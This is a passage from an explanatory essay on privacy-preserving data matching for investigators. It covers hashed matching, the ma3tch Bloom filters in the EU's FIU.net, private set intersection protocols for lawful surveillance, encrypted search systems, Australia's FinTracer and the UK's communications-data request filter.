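If each person uses one address, Dee's address must have visited sites 1, 2 and 4, because nobody can buy from a site without visiting it. Only address 3 visited all three, so it is Dee's. Cal bought at sites 2 and 4, which fits addresses 3 and 4, so Cal's is address 4. Ann fits addresses 1 and 3, so Ann's is address 1, which leaves address 2 for Ben. This identifies all four visitors without using any information in the addresses themselves.

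In ANNA, a person's codes take the place of the internet address, and hotels, airlines and shops take the place of the websites. The matcher can link the same codes to a particular hotel, car rental desk and pharmacy. Comparing these visits with credit card or loyalty card records, which show where named people went, reveals whose codes they are. Sweeney concluded that ANNA offered "false privacy protection."

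Adding places makes the attack easier. Twenty places allow about a million trails, so most people's would be unusual. A secret key doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker never computes a hash and only needs each person's codes to stay the same across companies. Giving each company a different key would keep the attacker from assembling trails, but the matcher could then no longer tell that the hotel's guest and the rental desk's customer were the same person, which is much of the reason customers buy entity resolution.

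The attack depends on who does the matching. A third party that holds only codes has no named trails to compare them with. A government agency that does its own matching can often get card records, sometimes without a judge's approval, so the codes are at best pseudonyms to the agency. Linking scattered traces has also become easier since 2005, in part because language models can now do it from ordinary text.

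In 2006, according to Greene, Jonas held that the technology protected privacy as well as it found information. Jonas's later case for it is more modest. By 2019 Jonas was promoting software from a newer company, Senzing, which offered "selective field hashing." The parties hash the fields that identify people, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and a third party returns pointers to records with something in common. Each side then looks at its own file and decides whether law and policy allow a fuller conversation.

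Jonas's favorite example is the Electronic Registration Information Center, which helps American states keep their voter rolls current and has used the software since 2012. It wanted hashing in case somebody tapped its network or stole its matched database. Hashing does protect against both if the key stays secret, but neither threat has much to do with what the people running the system can find out, which was Sweeney's concern.

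Another of Jonas's examples is from 2017, when two undercover teams of Detroit police, one posing as drug dealers and the other as buyers, tried to arrest each other. Jonas argues that hashing the details of each operation would have revealed the shared location in time without exposing either team's plans. It probably would have, but a city has only a few hundred thousand addresses to guess, so keeping the plans secret would have depended on a key and a trusted third party. A discreet clerk with both lists could also have spotted the conflict, without any hashing.

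### Six steps in ma3tch

The largest documented use of the idea by investigators is in Europe. Every EU country has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyzes them, and passes relevant findings to the police. If a launderer moves money through five countries, all five units may have records on that person without any of them knowing about the others' records.

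Traditionally, an investigator who wanted information from abroad sent the suspect's name with the request. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021), a legal study from the University of Groningen, describes two drawbacks. The requests go through slow official channels, and most offices that receive the name have no use for it and no need to know that the person is under investigation.

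The Dutch justice ministry developed a method called ma3tch to avoid this. The "a3" stands for "autonomous anonymous analysis." ANNA needed an intermediary, but with ma3tch one office sends another a single scrambled object, called a filter, and the recipient does the comparison itself. Financial intelligence units added ma3tch in April 2014 to FIU.net, the network that connects them. FCInet, a separate network for tax and financial crime investigators, also uses it. FCInet grew out of a 2015 meeting of heads of tax crime investigation in Amsterdam, and Dutch, British and Belgian investigators ran the pilot.

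Geelhoed and Hoving divide the process into six steps. They explain it with a toy example from an FCInet presentation, whose suspects come from *The Godfather*:

1. Select the data. The sending office chooses which records go in. It can include all its suspects, only those in VAT fraud cases, or a single name.
2. Standardize it. Software puts names in the same order, removes special characters and gives all dates one format.
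3. Process each record. Algorithms reduce a name and birth date to a few numbers. One number in the example is a count of the letter N, and another multiplies the last two digits of the birth year. Johnny Fontane, born in 1952, ends up as 4, 6, 10, 14, 20, 24 and 25.
4. Create the filter. The software pools everybody's numbers. Philip Tattaglia adds 3, 7, 9, 10, 15, 24 and 26, and Luca Brasi adds 2, 6, 9, 12, 17, 21 and 28. The filter is a row of 30 positions, with a 1 wherever somebody has that number and a 0 everywhere else. Seventeen positions contain a 1.
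5. Share it. The sender decides which partners get the filter. It can replace or delete the filter later, and it can give different partners different versions.
6. Use it. The recipient turns its own suspects into numbers with the same algorithms. Moe Greene's numbers include 18, where the filter has a 0, so the sender does not have him under that name and birth date. All of Brasi's positions contain a 1, so the sender probably knows him.

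Pooling the numbers makes it harder to separate out one person's data from a filter than from a list of codes. Fontane and Tattaglia both have the number 10, and a single 1 in the filter represents both. No set of codes belongs to one person, so an attacker can't trace anyone from one company to another as in Sweeney's attack.

Only the recipient learns of a match, and the sender finds out only if the recipient follows up with a formal request for information. This protects the recipient's investigation and appeals to offices that do not want a foreign partner to know whom they are interested in. It also means that the sender cannot check how its filter is used. Geelhoed and Hoving note that an office can test any of its suspects against a filter of money launderers, including people it suspects of something else. They doubt that anyone could write a workable rule against this, because countries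 classify offenses differently. A filter also has no expiry date, so an old one can keep producing matches until the sender replaces it or somebody deletes it.

### How often a filter is wrong

The toy filter is a Bloom filter, one of the techniques that ma3tch can use. A Bloom filter starts as a row of m zeros. To add a name, the software runs it through k different hash formulas, each of which picks one position, and writes a 1 in each of those positions. To test a name, the software computes its k positions. If any of them has a 0, the name is certainly absent. If all of them have a 1, the name may be there, or other names may have filled in the same positions by chance.

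The toy filter gives false matches fairly often. Seventeen of its 30 positions contain a 1, so if a stranger's seven numbers fell at random, they would all land on a 1 about 2 percent of the time. For example, someone whose numbers were 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 would match without being any of the three men.

The general formula takes a few steps. After n names, the software has written a 1 to a random position kn times. The chance that a given position escaped every time is (1 − 1/m) multiplied by itself kn times, which is very close to e^(−kn/m). The chance that it contains a 1 is therefore 1 − e^(−kn/m). A stranger matches only if all k positions contain a 1, so the false-match rate is

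(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

If a unit puts 10,000 names into a filter of 100,000 positions with 7 hashes, kn/m is 0.7 and about half of the positions contain a 1. The chance that all seven positions for a name not on the list contain a 1 is about 0.8 percent, so a million searches for people who are not on the list would produce about 8,000 false matches. The filter takes up 12.5 kilobytes.

Seven hashes give a filter of this size its lowest false-match rate. With three, a stranger has fewer tests to pass and the rate rises to 1.7 percent, while 14 hashes fill the row with so many 1s that it rises to 1.9 percent. The size of the row relative to the number of names has a larger effect. If the unit put 20,000 names in the same row, the rate would rise to about 14 percent.

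Ma3tch lets the sender deliberately make the filter less precise. Geelhoed and Hoving give settings from one false match in 1,000 to one in seven, and an office with sensitive data may prefer a higher rate. They write that, at the extreme, a match means almost nothing.

Deliberately allowing false matches helps protect against guessing. A recipient has the algorithms, so in principle it could test everyone in a population register. At one false match per 1,000 people tested, checking the EU's 450 million people against a filter of 10,000 names would return all 10,000 and about 450,000 others, so a match would have only about a 2 percent chance of being real. At one in seven, the 10,000 would be mixed with about 64 million false matches.

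The same error does little to protect someone whom the recipient already suspects. If an office tests 500 suspects and 50 of them are on the sender's list, the more precise setting produces those 50 matches and probably no false ones. The vaguer setting adds about 64 false matches, so a match is slightly more likely to be false than true. This weak protection for suspects suits the purpose of the exchange, which is to tell investigators about people already in their files.

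The protection weakens if a list is shared more than once. If two partners held filters of the same list with different random errors, they could keep only the people who matched both. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per filter, checking the whole EU population this way would leave about 450 false matches instead of 450,000, and would come close to revealing the sender's list. FCInet forbids using a filter outside its own system, which reduces this risk as long as the members comply.

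### Whether a filter is personal data

Two assessments disagreed on whether a filter is anonymous or personal data. If it is anonymous, European data protection law does not apply and offices can send filters to each other freely. If it is personal data, the sender needs a legal basis, and the recipient may use it only for compatible purposes.

Balboni and Macenaite (2013), in *Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action*, considered ma3tch in FIU.net before the units had started using it. They applied the UK data protection regulator's test of whether a "motivated intruder" with no prior knowledge could identify anyone. They thought this unlikely because the filters scramble and pool the data. They therefore argued that ma3tch compared anonymous profiles, so "data protection duties and obligations fall away."

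Geelhoed and Hoving accepted most of the definitions in this argument but thought it considered the wrong person. A thief who intercepts a filter may learn nothing, but the intended recipient has the algorithms and a database of suspects, and the purpose of the exchange is to tell it something about people it can name. A match also tells the recipient more than that the sender knows the person. If the filter contains only VAT fraud suspects, the recipient learns that a foreign authority links this person to VAT fraud.

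The researchers concluded that the filters should count as pseudonymized personal data, so data protection law applies. They could not agree on whether a filter is personal data even if it never produces a match, or becomes personal data only when somebody matches. They did agree that anything leading to a match had been personal data when it was sent.

The Groningen argument is the better one, and it goes against the interests of FCInet, which paid for the study. An earlier version of the study recommended keeping tax authorities and criminal investigators apart because each collects data for its own purposes, so FCInet split its members into two networks. FCInet now says that ma3tch pseudonymizes data. Under EU law, that conflicts with another page on its website, which still promises matching "without collecting or sharing personal information."

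EU police forces exchange data in a similar way. Under a 2008 decision of the member states, a force can compare an unnamed DNA profile or fingerprint with those held in another country, and it receives only a hit or no hit. After a hit, it has to request the person's details under the other country's law. The decision calls the profiles anonymous and says that "additional" personal data follows a hit. Geelhoed and Hoving point out that "additional" implies the hit already tells the police something about a person. The protection is also weaker than in ma3tch, because the police withhold the name but do not blur the profile, which is a precise identifier.

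### FIU.net in use

Since 2015, an EU directive has required the financial intelligence units to cooperate in using modern technology to match their data "in an anonymous way." According to the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), they were slow to do so and had not used ma3tch to its full potential. Fifteen units used it in February 2017 and 18 in December, some after prodding by Europol, the EU police agency that then hosted the network. The number of filters rose from 90 at the end of 2016 to 126 in April 2018.

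Poor secrecy does not seem to have been what held them back, since units also neglected the parts of FIU.net that did not use hashing. In 2018, 16 countries each sent fewer than 100 reports to other units on their own initiative, and six did not use that function at all. The system had recurrent technical faults, and four units told the Commission that they used a rival international network as an equal alternative.

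A filter gives its result at once, but the details of a match have to be requested in the ordinary way. According to the Commission's figures, most units replied to such requests within a month, and five gave a month as their average, while police forces using other EU channels usually wait a few days.

A rebuilt FIU.net went live on February 3, 2025, and it kept ma3tch. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that units can run hit-or-no-hit searches on each other's data in real time and "in a pseudonymous manner." The Commission now uses the Groningen researchers' word instead of the directive's "anonymous." The network was to connect 30 units and Europol once Iceland and Liechtenstein were added.

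The Commission has to hand FIU.net over to the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new EU agency in Frankfurt, by July 10, 2027. AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) calls for a detailed transfer plan by the end of 2026, along with a review of a study on optimizing the system. In July 2026 AMLA (2026) finished common templates for what units send each other through FIU.net, with full technical integration due by July 2028. Standard formats should also help with matching, since much of the work is getting two countries to write a name the same way.

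The units will also have more data to put into filters. *Financial Intelligence Units (FIUs) in the Anti-Money Laundering Regime under Reform* reports that they already handle information about people with no necessary connection to crime, and that a 2024 directive gives them immediate, direct access to long lists of financial and administrative records. These lists are a legal minimum. As with the airline match, the method does not limit whom an office may put on its own list.

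It is hard to say how useful any of this has been. The Commission's 2019 account of ma3tch gives the number of units and filters, and the relaunch announcement lists functions, but neither gives the number of matches, how many were false, or how many investigations they helped. These figures are difficult to collect because a sender learns of a match only if the recipient asks for more information. Only recipients could count the matches, and they would learn which were real only after making the slow formal requests that ma3tch was supposed to reduce.

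## Secure multiparty matching, 2013 to today

Matching on hashes works only if someone keeps a key secret or a neutral party does the comparing. By 2003 cryptographers had published a method that needs neither. They gained a strong reason to apply it to surveillance in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. One program could capture up to 5 billion phone location records a day, according to Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*.

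In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford point out that the NSA's CO-TRAVELER program used set intersection, which finds the items that several lists have in common. Cryptographers already knew how to do this with lists that nobody could read. Feigenbaum and Ford had already taken up the problem at Yale with Aaron Segal, a fellow computer scientist. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) cited the Snowden disclosures as part of their motivation and asked whether agencies could find unidentified suspects without running a dragnet.

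The Yale group disagreed with the many people who had concluded from the disclosures that citizens must choose between privacy and safety. Some colleagues told the group that cryptographers should not help intelligence agencies at all. Feigenbaum and Ford replied that democratic governments would keep seeking private data whatever cryptographers did, because voters want them to catch criminals and terrorists.

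### Encryption in either order

Private set intersection is the cryptographers' name for secure multiparty matching. One method uses a kind of encryption in which the order of the keys makes no difference. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, give an example from a 2003 paper by Agrawal, Evfimievski and Srikant. To encrypt the number x with the key e, raise x to the power e, divide by a large prime number p, and keep the remainder:

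f(x) = x^e mod p

If the prime is 23, encrypting the number 2 with the key 3 gives 2 to the power 3, which is 8. Encrypting that 8 with the key 5 gives 8 to the power 5, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. Using the keys in the other order also gives 16, since 2 to the power 5 is 32, which leaves 9, and 9 to the power 3 is 729, which leaves 16. The results match because both orders raise 2 to the power 15.

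In the earlier example of the airline and the security agency, the number 2 stands for William O'Hara. The airline's secret key is 3 and the agency's is 5. Each list has one other person on it.

| Entry | Number | After its owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: O'Hara | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Airline: another passenger | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Agency: O'Hara | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Agency: another suspect | 6 | 2 | 8 |

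The airline shuffles its codes, 8 and 4, and sends them to the agency, which applies its own key and gets 16 and 12. The agency sends the airline 9 and 2. The airline applies its key and returns 16 and 8 in the same order. Because 16 appears in both results, the agency sees that the first person on its list is also on the airline's. It learns nothing about the other passenger, and the airline learns only that the watch list has two entries.

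The two sides never share a key, so the phone book attack fails. The airline can encrypt every name in the phone book with its own key, but it can't add the agency's key, so it has nothing to compare with the agency's codes. With a prime as small as 23, the airline could try every possible key, so real systems use primes with hundreds of digits. The formula also preserves multiplication, so the agency's code for 6 is its code for 2 times its code for 3. An attacker could exploit such relationships, so real systems hash each name into a number before encrypting it.

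### The High Country Bandits

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who were robbing banks in rural areas. Surveillance video didn't show their faces, but a witness had seen one of them using a cell phone. According to *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020), the FBI asked phone companies for four "tower dumps," each listing every phone that had connected to a particular cell tower around the time of a robbery. Only two of the 150,000 numbers in the dumps appeared near all four robberies. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) instead describes three robbed banks and a single matching phone, whose owner the FBI arrested and proved to be one of the robbers.

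On either account, the FBI had the numbers of nearly 150,000 people who had only been near a bank. Segal and colleagues noted that no procedure existed to show whether the FBI kept those numbers, investigated any of the people or passed the lists to other agencies.

They proposed that several government agencies do the matching together. Their tests used three, which they thought a reasonable number because it could correspond to the three branches of government. Each agency has a permanent private key and makes a temporary key for each match. The procedure runs as follows:

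1. A repository holds the tower records only in encrypted form, under the public keys of all three agencies. The encryption, called ElGamal, mixes in a new random number each time, so the same phone looks different in every dump.
2. The agencies agree on which sets of records to compare.
3. The first agency removes its own ElGamal layer from every record and adds a layer with its temporary key, using the power formula above. It can't read anything, because the other two agencies' ElGamal layers are still in place.
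4. The other two agencies do the same in turn. Each record now has three temporary layers and no ElGamal layers. The power formula always gives the same code for the same input, so a phone that was near every robbery now has the same code in every set.
5. The agencies count the codes that all the sets share. If there are far more than they expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody will be able to read the results.
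6. Otherwise they remove the temporary layers from the shared codes only, and then destroy the temporary keys.

ElGamal encryption is randomized, so the same number can encrypt to different pairs. Suppose the prime is 23 and an agency's private key is 6. The number 3 might be encrypted as 16 and 12 in one dump and as 13 and 18 in another. To decrypt a pair, the agency raises the first number to the power 6, takes the remainder after dividing by 23, and divides the second number by that remainder. For the first pair the remainder is 4, and 12 divided by 4 is 3. For the second it is 6, and 18 divided by 6 is also 3.

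In the bandits' case, the FBI would have learned the two numbers that Lux reports, and the rest would have stayed encrypted. No agency could have run the search alone, and each would have known how often the others ran one. But every agency can also veto legitimate searches, and if one lost its permanent key, nobody could match the stored records.

The agencies also learn slightly more than the result. In step 4 they can see how many phones were near two or three of the robberies, but not which phones.

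Police have kept using phone location data in readable form. Schneier's *Identifying People Using Cell Phone Location Data* reports that investigators identified two men who attacked four electrical substations in Washington State in December 2022 from phone data that allegedly placed both near all four. Schneier thought the search was probably unconstitutional. FindLaw describes a burglary investigation in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, in which T-Mobile's records showed four phone identifiers near each break-in.

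### Following a chain of calls

Tower dumps help when investigators know places and times, but when they know a person, they often turn to contact chaining. If people have 30 contacts each, a search three steps out from one suspect reaches about 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant. In 2016, Segal and colleagues designed a second procedure, for contact chaining, that leaves the call records with the phone companies.

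The agencies agree on a warrant that specifies the target's phone number, the number of steps and a contact limit. They encrypt the target's number so that only the target's phone company can read it. The company sends back the number encrypted under all the agencies' keys, and this encrypted copy goes into the results. It also sends the numbers of the target's contacts, each encrypted so that only that contact's phone company can read it. The agencies forward these to the right companies, which respond in the same way, until the search reaches the permitted number of steps.

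The contact limit keeps a search from spreading through numbers that many people call, such as that of the most popular pizza shop in town. Without it, everyone who had recently ordered a pizza there would be two steps from any suspect who had ordered one. The shop's number still goes into the results, but the search doesn't continue to its other customers. The limits are hard to evade because a phone company ignores any message that lacks a signature from every agency, so one agency can stop a search from going further than the warrant allows by refusing to sign.

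The result is a list of encrypted numbers that no single agency can read. To identify anyone, the agencies use the matching procedure to compare the list with another set, such as a tower dump. In *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford also suggest comparing it with the encrypted numbers of people on a terrorist watch list.

Each phone company learns which of its customers the search reached and how far they are from the target. The researchers regarded this as a check on the government. An agency worried about leaks would probably disagree, and for that case the researchers sketched a variant that would hide this information from the companies.

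These are the times they measured, with three servers acting as agencies and, for chaining, four more acting as phone companies:

| Procedure | Encrypted numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, 2014 software | 150,000 | 116.2 minutes |
| Matching, 2016 software | 150,000 | 10.5 minutes |
| Contact chaining | 937 | 6.9 seconds |
| Contact chaining | 27,338 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Contact chaining | 149,535 | 10.4 minutes |

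The matching test was the size of the bandits' case, with 50,000 numbers on each server. Most of the improvement since 2014 came from better hardware and processing many numbers at once. The chaining tests used friendships among 1.6 million members of Pokec, a Slovak social network, instead of phone calls.

Encryption greatly increased the processor time needed for chaining. The phone companies' servers spent an average of 0.058 seconds on each number, or about 2.4 hours for the largest search, which never took more than ten seconds without encryption. But 2.4 hours of processor time costs very little, and a ten-minute wait is acceptable in an investigation that takes days.

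These times are more practical for a police investigation than for the NSA. The time for chaining grows with the number of people the search reaches, not with the size of the phone network, so searching a national network need not take much longer than searching Pokec. But matching has to process every record in every set. At the 2016 speed, the three servers would need about eight months to process 5 billion location records, as many as the NSA program could capture in a day. The work divides easily among machines, so a rich agency could buy more servers, but it would need about 240 times as many just to keep up.

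### The National Research Council's options

The National Research Council published its study in 2015, between the two Yale papers. Its committee found no software that could replace records nobody had kept, but it was more hopeful about controlling how analysts use the records an agency keeps.

The committee described a database behind a barrier, with a program called the guard at the only entrance. The guard checks each query against the rules and logs both the query and the answer. This design is safe only if the software inside the barrier works properly, and a general-purpose database has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to check. The committee therefore proposed giving the database only encrypted data and requiring it to supply evidence for its answers. If an analyst asks who has been in contact with a target, the database has to return the call records behind each name,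 and the guard checks that every record involves the target. This check ensures that the answer includes nobody extra, but it can't detect whether the database left somebody out.

Ideally the database would also compute on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on data while it stays encrypted, but the committee judged that the best methods of the time were at least a million times too slow. Faster methods reveal something about the data. One kind always encrypts the same value in the same way, so an observer can see which records share a value. Another preserves the order of values, so that the database can search for everyone over 20. If a column includes every age from 18 to 90, a thief who knows that range can sort the encrypted values and work out everybody's age.

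The committee thought the agencies could deploy everything it described within five years, except fully homomorphic encryption. It did not recommend doing so, because it thought policymakers should weigh the expense and the lost capability.

The committee also considered leaving call records with the phone companies, as the Yale chaining procedure does. A company has less reason than an intelligence agency to break the rules, but it may be slow or unwilling to help, and each link in a chain of calls may need a separate query to a different company. The Yale tests suggest that encryption would add little to the delay, but they used cooperative servers, and the committee was worried about uncooperative companies.

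### Searching an encrypted database

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, was already funding research in this area through its Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) program. Kolesnikov (2014), a cryptographer on one of the SPAR teams, linked the program's origins to the Director of National Intelligence's office, which has a deputy for civil liberties. IARPA required a system that could search 100 million records, or 10 terabytes, while protecting both the data and the query.

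Pappas, Krell, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote in *Blind Seer* (2014) that almost all earlier practical work either allowed only simple queries, such as keyword searches, or protected privacy weakly. Their system, also called Blind Seer, handles combined conditions, such as everyone named Bob who is over 20. The server stores encrypted data it can't read and doesn't learn the query. The searcher gets only the matching records, and only if the query complies with a policy.

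Blind Seer arranges its index as a tree of encrypted Bloom filters, the rows of ones and zeros that ma3tch also uses. The searcher and the server work down the tree, jointly computing at each branch whether a match could lie below it. Neither can read the filters, but both see which branches the search followed, so two identical searches look alike.

In *SoK*, Fuller, Varia and colleagues (2017) compared such systems. Blind Seer took 1.2 to 4 times as long as an ordinary database on most queries. SisoSPIR took about six times as long as MySQL, a standard database program, and OSPIR-OXT was about ten times slower when the data was already in memory. These slowdowns are small compared with the millionfold slowdown that the National Research Council reported for fully homomorphic encryption. The systems avoid most of that slowdown by handling only certain kinds of search and by letting some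 information leak, such as the path a search takes through Blind Seer's tree.

Another weakness of Blind Seer, and a serious one for surveillance, was its assumption that searchers would follow the procedure. A system that relies on this would do little to stop someone like the Los Angeles officer who looked up an ex-girlfriend. A follow-up paper meant to fix the problem, *Malicious-Client Security in Blind Seer*, acknowledged that a malicious user could easily cheat and called this a major shortcoming, particularly for access control and data protection.

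Few of the other systems tried to enforce rules on searchers. Fuller and colleagues found that most assumed either a single owner who stores data with an untrusted company or a searcher whose queries nobody needs to approve. Those assumptions suit businesses using cloud storage, and Google and Microsoft already sold encrypted search products. An intelligence agency that runs its own database instead needs protection from the people searching it.

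### False inputs, misspelled names and repeated runs

The Yale procedures rely on the same kind of assumption as Blind Seer. Segal and colleagues guarantee privacy if the parties are "honest-but-curious," meaning that they follow the steps but study everything they receive. At least one agency must also refuse to conspire with the others, and no phone company may conspire with an agency. The researchers argued that phone companies had no business reason to cheat and would risk legal action. This is plausible for a company but less reassuring for an agency with a theory about a suspect, and the researchers acknowledged that a rogue agent might alter a phone company's data to incriminate somebody. They suggested that later versions could require each party to prove mathematically that it had followed the steps.

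A false list can do harm even when everyone follows the protocol. Anyone can encrypt a phone number with the agencies' public keys, so an agency could encrypt every number in a state and submit the result as a tower dump. Matching it with a real dump would reveal every number in the real one. The other agencies would notice the size of the result and refuse to decrypt it. But the size would not warn them if the false dump contained only the numbers of forty journalists, and the match would show which of them had been near the tower. Preventing this requires proof of where each set came from, such as a phone company's signature.

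Li and colleagues describe a related weakness of private set intersection in general. Someone who can run it repeatedly can recover the other party's entire dataset. Limiting the length of each list only slows this down. If the agency could test 10,000 names at a time against an airline's passengers, it would need 34,000 runs to cover the American population, and a computer could do them automatically. Researchers have proposed adding random errors to the results, which protects individuals just as noisy counts would have protected Hale's cash payment. But investigators would then miss some real matches or pursue false ones.

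Names are hard to match because the power formula, like a hash, turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Phone numbers and bank account numbers don't have this problem, and the Yale tests used only exact identifiers. For names, Li and colleagues describe splitting each into pairs of letters and hashing the pairs into a Bloom filter. In their example, "peter" fills seven positions and "pete" fills five, all among those seven. Doubling the number of shared positions and dividing by the total filled in both filters gives 10/12, a similarity of 0.83. This method tolerates typing errors, but being able to measure how similar two names are also helps somebody who is guessing names.

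None of these methods controls what happens after a match. The National Research Council noted that analysts share their results and copy them into ordinary spreadsheets. If 200 analysts each retrieve 50 different records and share them, one analyst may end up with all 10,000.

A perfectly accurate search can be objectionable too. In 1984 Justice William Brennan asked his Supreme Court colleagues to imagine a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine, and asked whether the police would use it at random or selectively. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) considers this question for searches that scan everyone and reveal only the guilty. It argues that courts should consider such a search reasonable only if the police conduct it evenhandedly, and should allow arrests only for misconduct bad enough to justify imprisonment. The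 Yale design could help with the first condition because several agencies have to approve each search, but the second depends on the criminal law.

Feigenbaum and Ford tried to answer other objections. Some critics said a court could set the limit on results so high that agencies would decrypt an entire tower dump. Feigenbaum and Ford agreed that surveillance worked this way at the time, but thought voters and judges could come to demand better. Others warned that officials would cite the research as proof that mass surveillance was harmless. The hardest warning to answer seems to be what they call "function drag." Phone and internet companies might one day stop creating the records that investigators use, and agencies with a privacy-preserving way to search those records would have a better argument for keeping them. Feigenbaum and Ford conceded this risk but went ahead because they saw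 no better alternative.

### Tracing money in Australia

Financial investigators have the clearest practical need for private matching. Li and colleagues point out that when a financial intelligence unit sends a bank a list of suspects, there is a risk of a tip-off, and the bank may also close a customer's account before anyone has proved anything. An innocent person then loses a bank account, or a guilty one moves to an institution where investigators can't see the money.

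A solution from 2004 uses a polynomial. Suppose the suspects are numbers 2 and 5. The unit writes down (x − 2)(x − 5), which multiplies out to x² − 7x + 10 and equals zero only for a suspect. It encrypts the coefficients 1, −7 and 10 and sends them to the bank, which can calculate with them but can't read them. For each customer, the bank computes the value of the polynomial, multiplies it by a random number, adds the customer's own number and returns the encrypted result. For customer 5 the polynomial equals zero, so the unit decrypts the result and sees 5. For customer 9 it equals 28. If the random number is 613, the result is 17,173, from which the unit learns nothing useful. The bank never finds out who matched.

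AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, has gone further with a system called FinTracer, which follows money through several banks. Li and colleagues illustrate it with fraud against the country's disability insurance scheme. Each bank attaches an encrypted 1 to any account that received a suspicious payment directly and an encrypted 0 to every other account. Whenever money moves from one bank to another, the sending bank passes on its account's tag, and the receiving bank adds it to the tag on its own account. The banks can add the tags but not read them. In the example, one account at bank A pays two accounts at bank B. Each of those pays a different account at bank C, and both bank C accounts pay the same account at bank D. After three rounds, AUSTRAC decrypts the tags and finds 1 on the account at bank A, 3 on each account at banks B and C, and 2 on the account at bank D.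 Any account with a tag above zero has received money that traces back to the scheme, and AUSTRAC can use its ordinary legal powers to ask the banks about it.

FinTracer avoids the two biggest obstacles in this field. It matches account numbers exactly, so misspelled names don't matter, and it only has to add encrypted numbers, which takes far less computation than fully homomorphic encryption. It also adds random noise at several steps to make it harder to reconstruct the banks' data from repeated runs. AUSTRAC has published the code. In August 2024, Li and colleagues classed FinTracer as an industrial-grade solution and counted FIU.net's hash-based ma3tch among the working systems. But they presented the wider network of agencies and banks computing on encrypted data as a possible way forward, and wrote that joint training of fraud-detection models across banks was progressing slowly, mainly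 for lack of reliable examples of fraud.

It is much harder to find out whether an intelligence agency like the NSA uses private matching. In 2015 the National Research Council knew that the NSA used some of the controls it had described, and thought the agency might use others not mentioned in briefings. IARPA had funded Blind Seer, but that doesn't show that any agency used it. In 2017 Feigenbaum and Ford wrote that adoption would take time, and they would have had good reason to mention an agency that had already adopted their methods. In *CoVault* (2025), De Viti, Sheff and colleagues wrote that liberal societies had so far refrained from large-scale analysis of personal data such as people's movements, arguably because they lacked secure systems that could handle billions of records. That may be true of public health research, but the NSA was already collecting billions of location records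 in 2013 without waiting for such a system.

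## Staged disclosure in police investigations, 2016 to 2026

Private matching keeps everyone from reading the records that do not match. In a simpler arrangement, one trusted body reads all the records and passes only some of them to the police. A 2016 British surveillance law provided for such a system, called the "request filter." That year Google also received its first warrant for data on every phone near a crime scene, and later worked out a three-step procedure with American police for answering such warrants. Both schemes apply the idea of selective revelation, which DARPA's advisers had proposed for intelligence analysts in 2002, to one authorized investigation at a time.

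### The UK request filter

The British government can order phone and internet companies to keep communications data for up to 12 months. This covers who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The government's *Investigatory Powers Bill* factsheet on the request filter gives the example of an unknown person suspected of crimes in three places. Without the filter, police looking for a phone that was at all three would ask the companies for every phone near each place at the right time, much as the FBI did in the High Country Bandits case. With the filter, the lists would go to a system run by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and police would see only the phones on all three.

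The Home Office's *Communications data code of practice*, in its June 2025 version, describes the steps:

1. An investigator applies for the data. A trained specialist, known as the single point of contact, advises on whether the filter would reduce the intrusion on other people.
2. An authorizing official weighs two disclosures, the one from the companies to the filter and the one from the filter to the police. The official can also set a maximum number of results.
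3. The filter works out which companies hold the data and requires them to send it. The companies do not learn the details of the processing.
4. The filter compares the sets of data and puts the records that fit into a results file.
5. If the file contains more results than the official allowed, the police do not get it. Otherwise it goes to the specialist.
6. The filter deletes the companies' data and the results, and keeps only its logs.

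The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* makes several of these steps compulsory. Every use of the filter needs a specific authorization, and the Home Office must destroy the data as soon as the authorization has served its purpose. It must also test the system regularly and report any serious processing error at once to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent official who oversees British surveillance.

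The limit in step 2 matters because a question can sound narrow and still match many people. Suppose a city has a million phones, and one in a hundred is near each crime scene at the relevant time. If people moved around at random, one scene would give the police 10,000 phones, two scenes would have 100 phones in common, and three would share about one innocent phone besides the criminal's. People do not move at random, so more innocent people can match. The code gives the example of Brighton station at 7:30 on a Monday and London Victoria at 9:00 the following Thursday, where many people are likely to have been at both because the stations are on a commuter line. A limit on results does not make such a question narrower, but it stops the answer from reaching the police.

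The code also weakens the protection by allowing police to use intermediate results if one company is slow to respond, before the filter has received all the data. In a search across three places, more phones will usually appear on both of the first two lists than on all three. The police would then see people whom the missing list would have excluded, although the filter would still have to complete the search.

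Deleting the data also prevents anyone from later showing a court how the filter reached its answer. The code suggests that police get a second authorization for the locations of the phone the filter identified. This seems a sensible solution because the second request concerns only one phone.

The filter reads everything it receives and is run by a single ministry, whereas the Yale procedures divide the keys among several agencies. The minister can designate people to read the data for support and maintenance. The campaign group Open Rights Group noted in *Investigatory Powers Act 2016/Request Filter* that an earlier draft of the code had private contractors operating the service.

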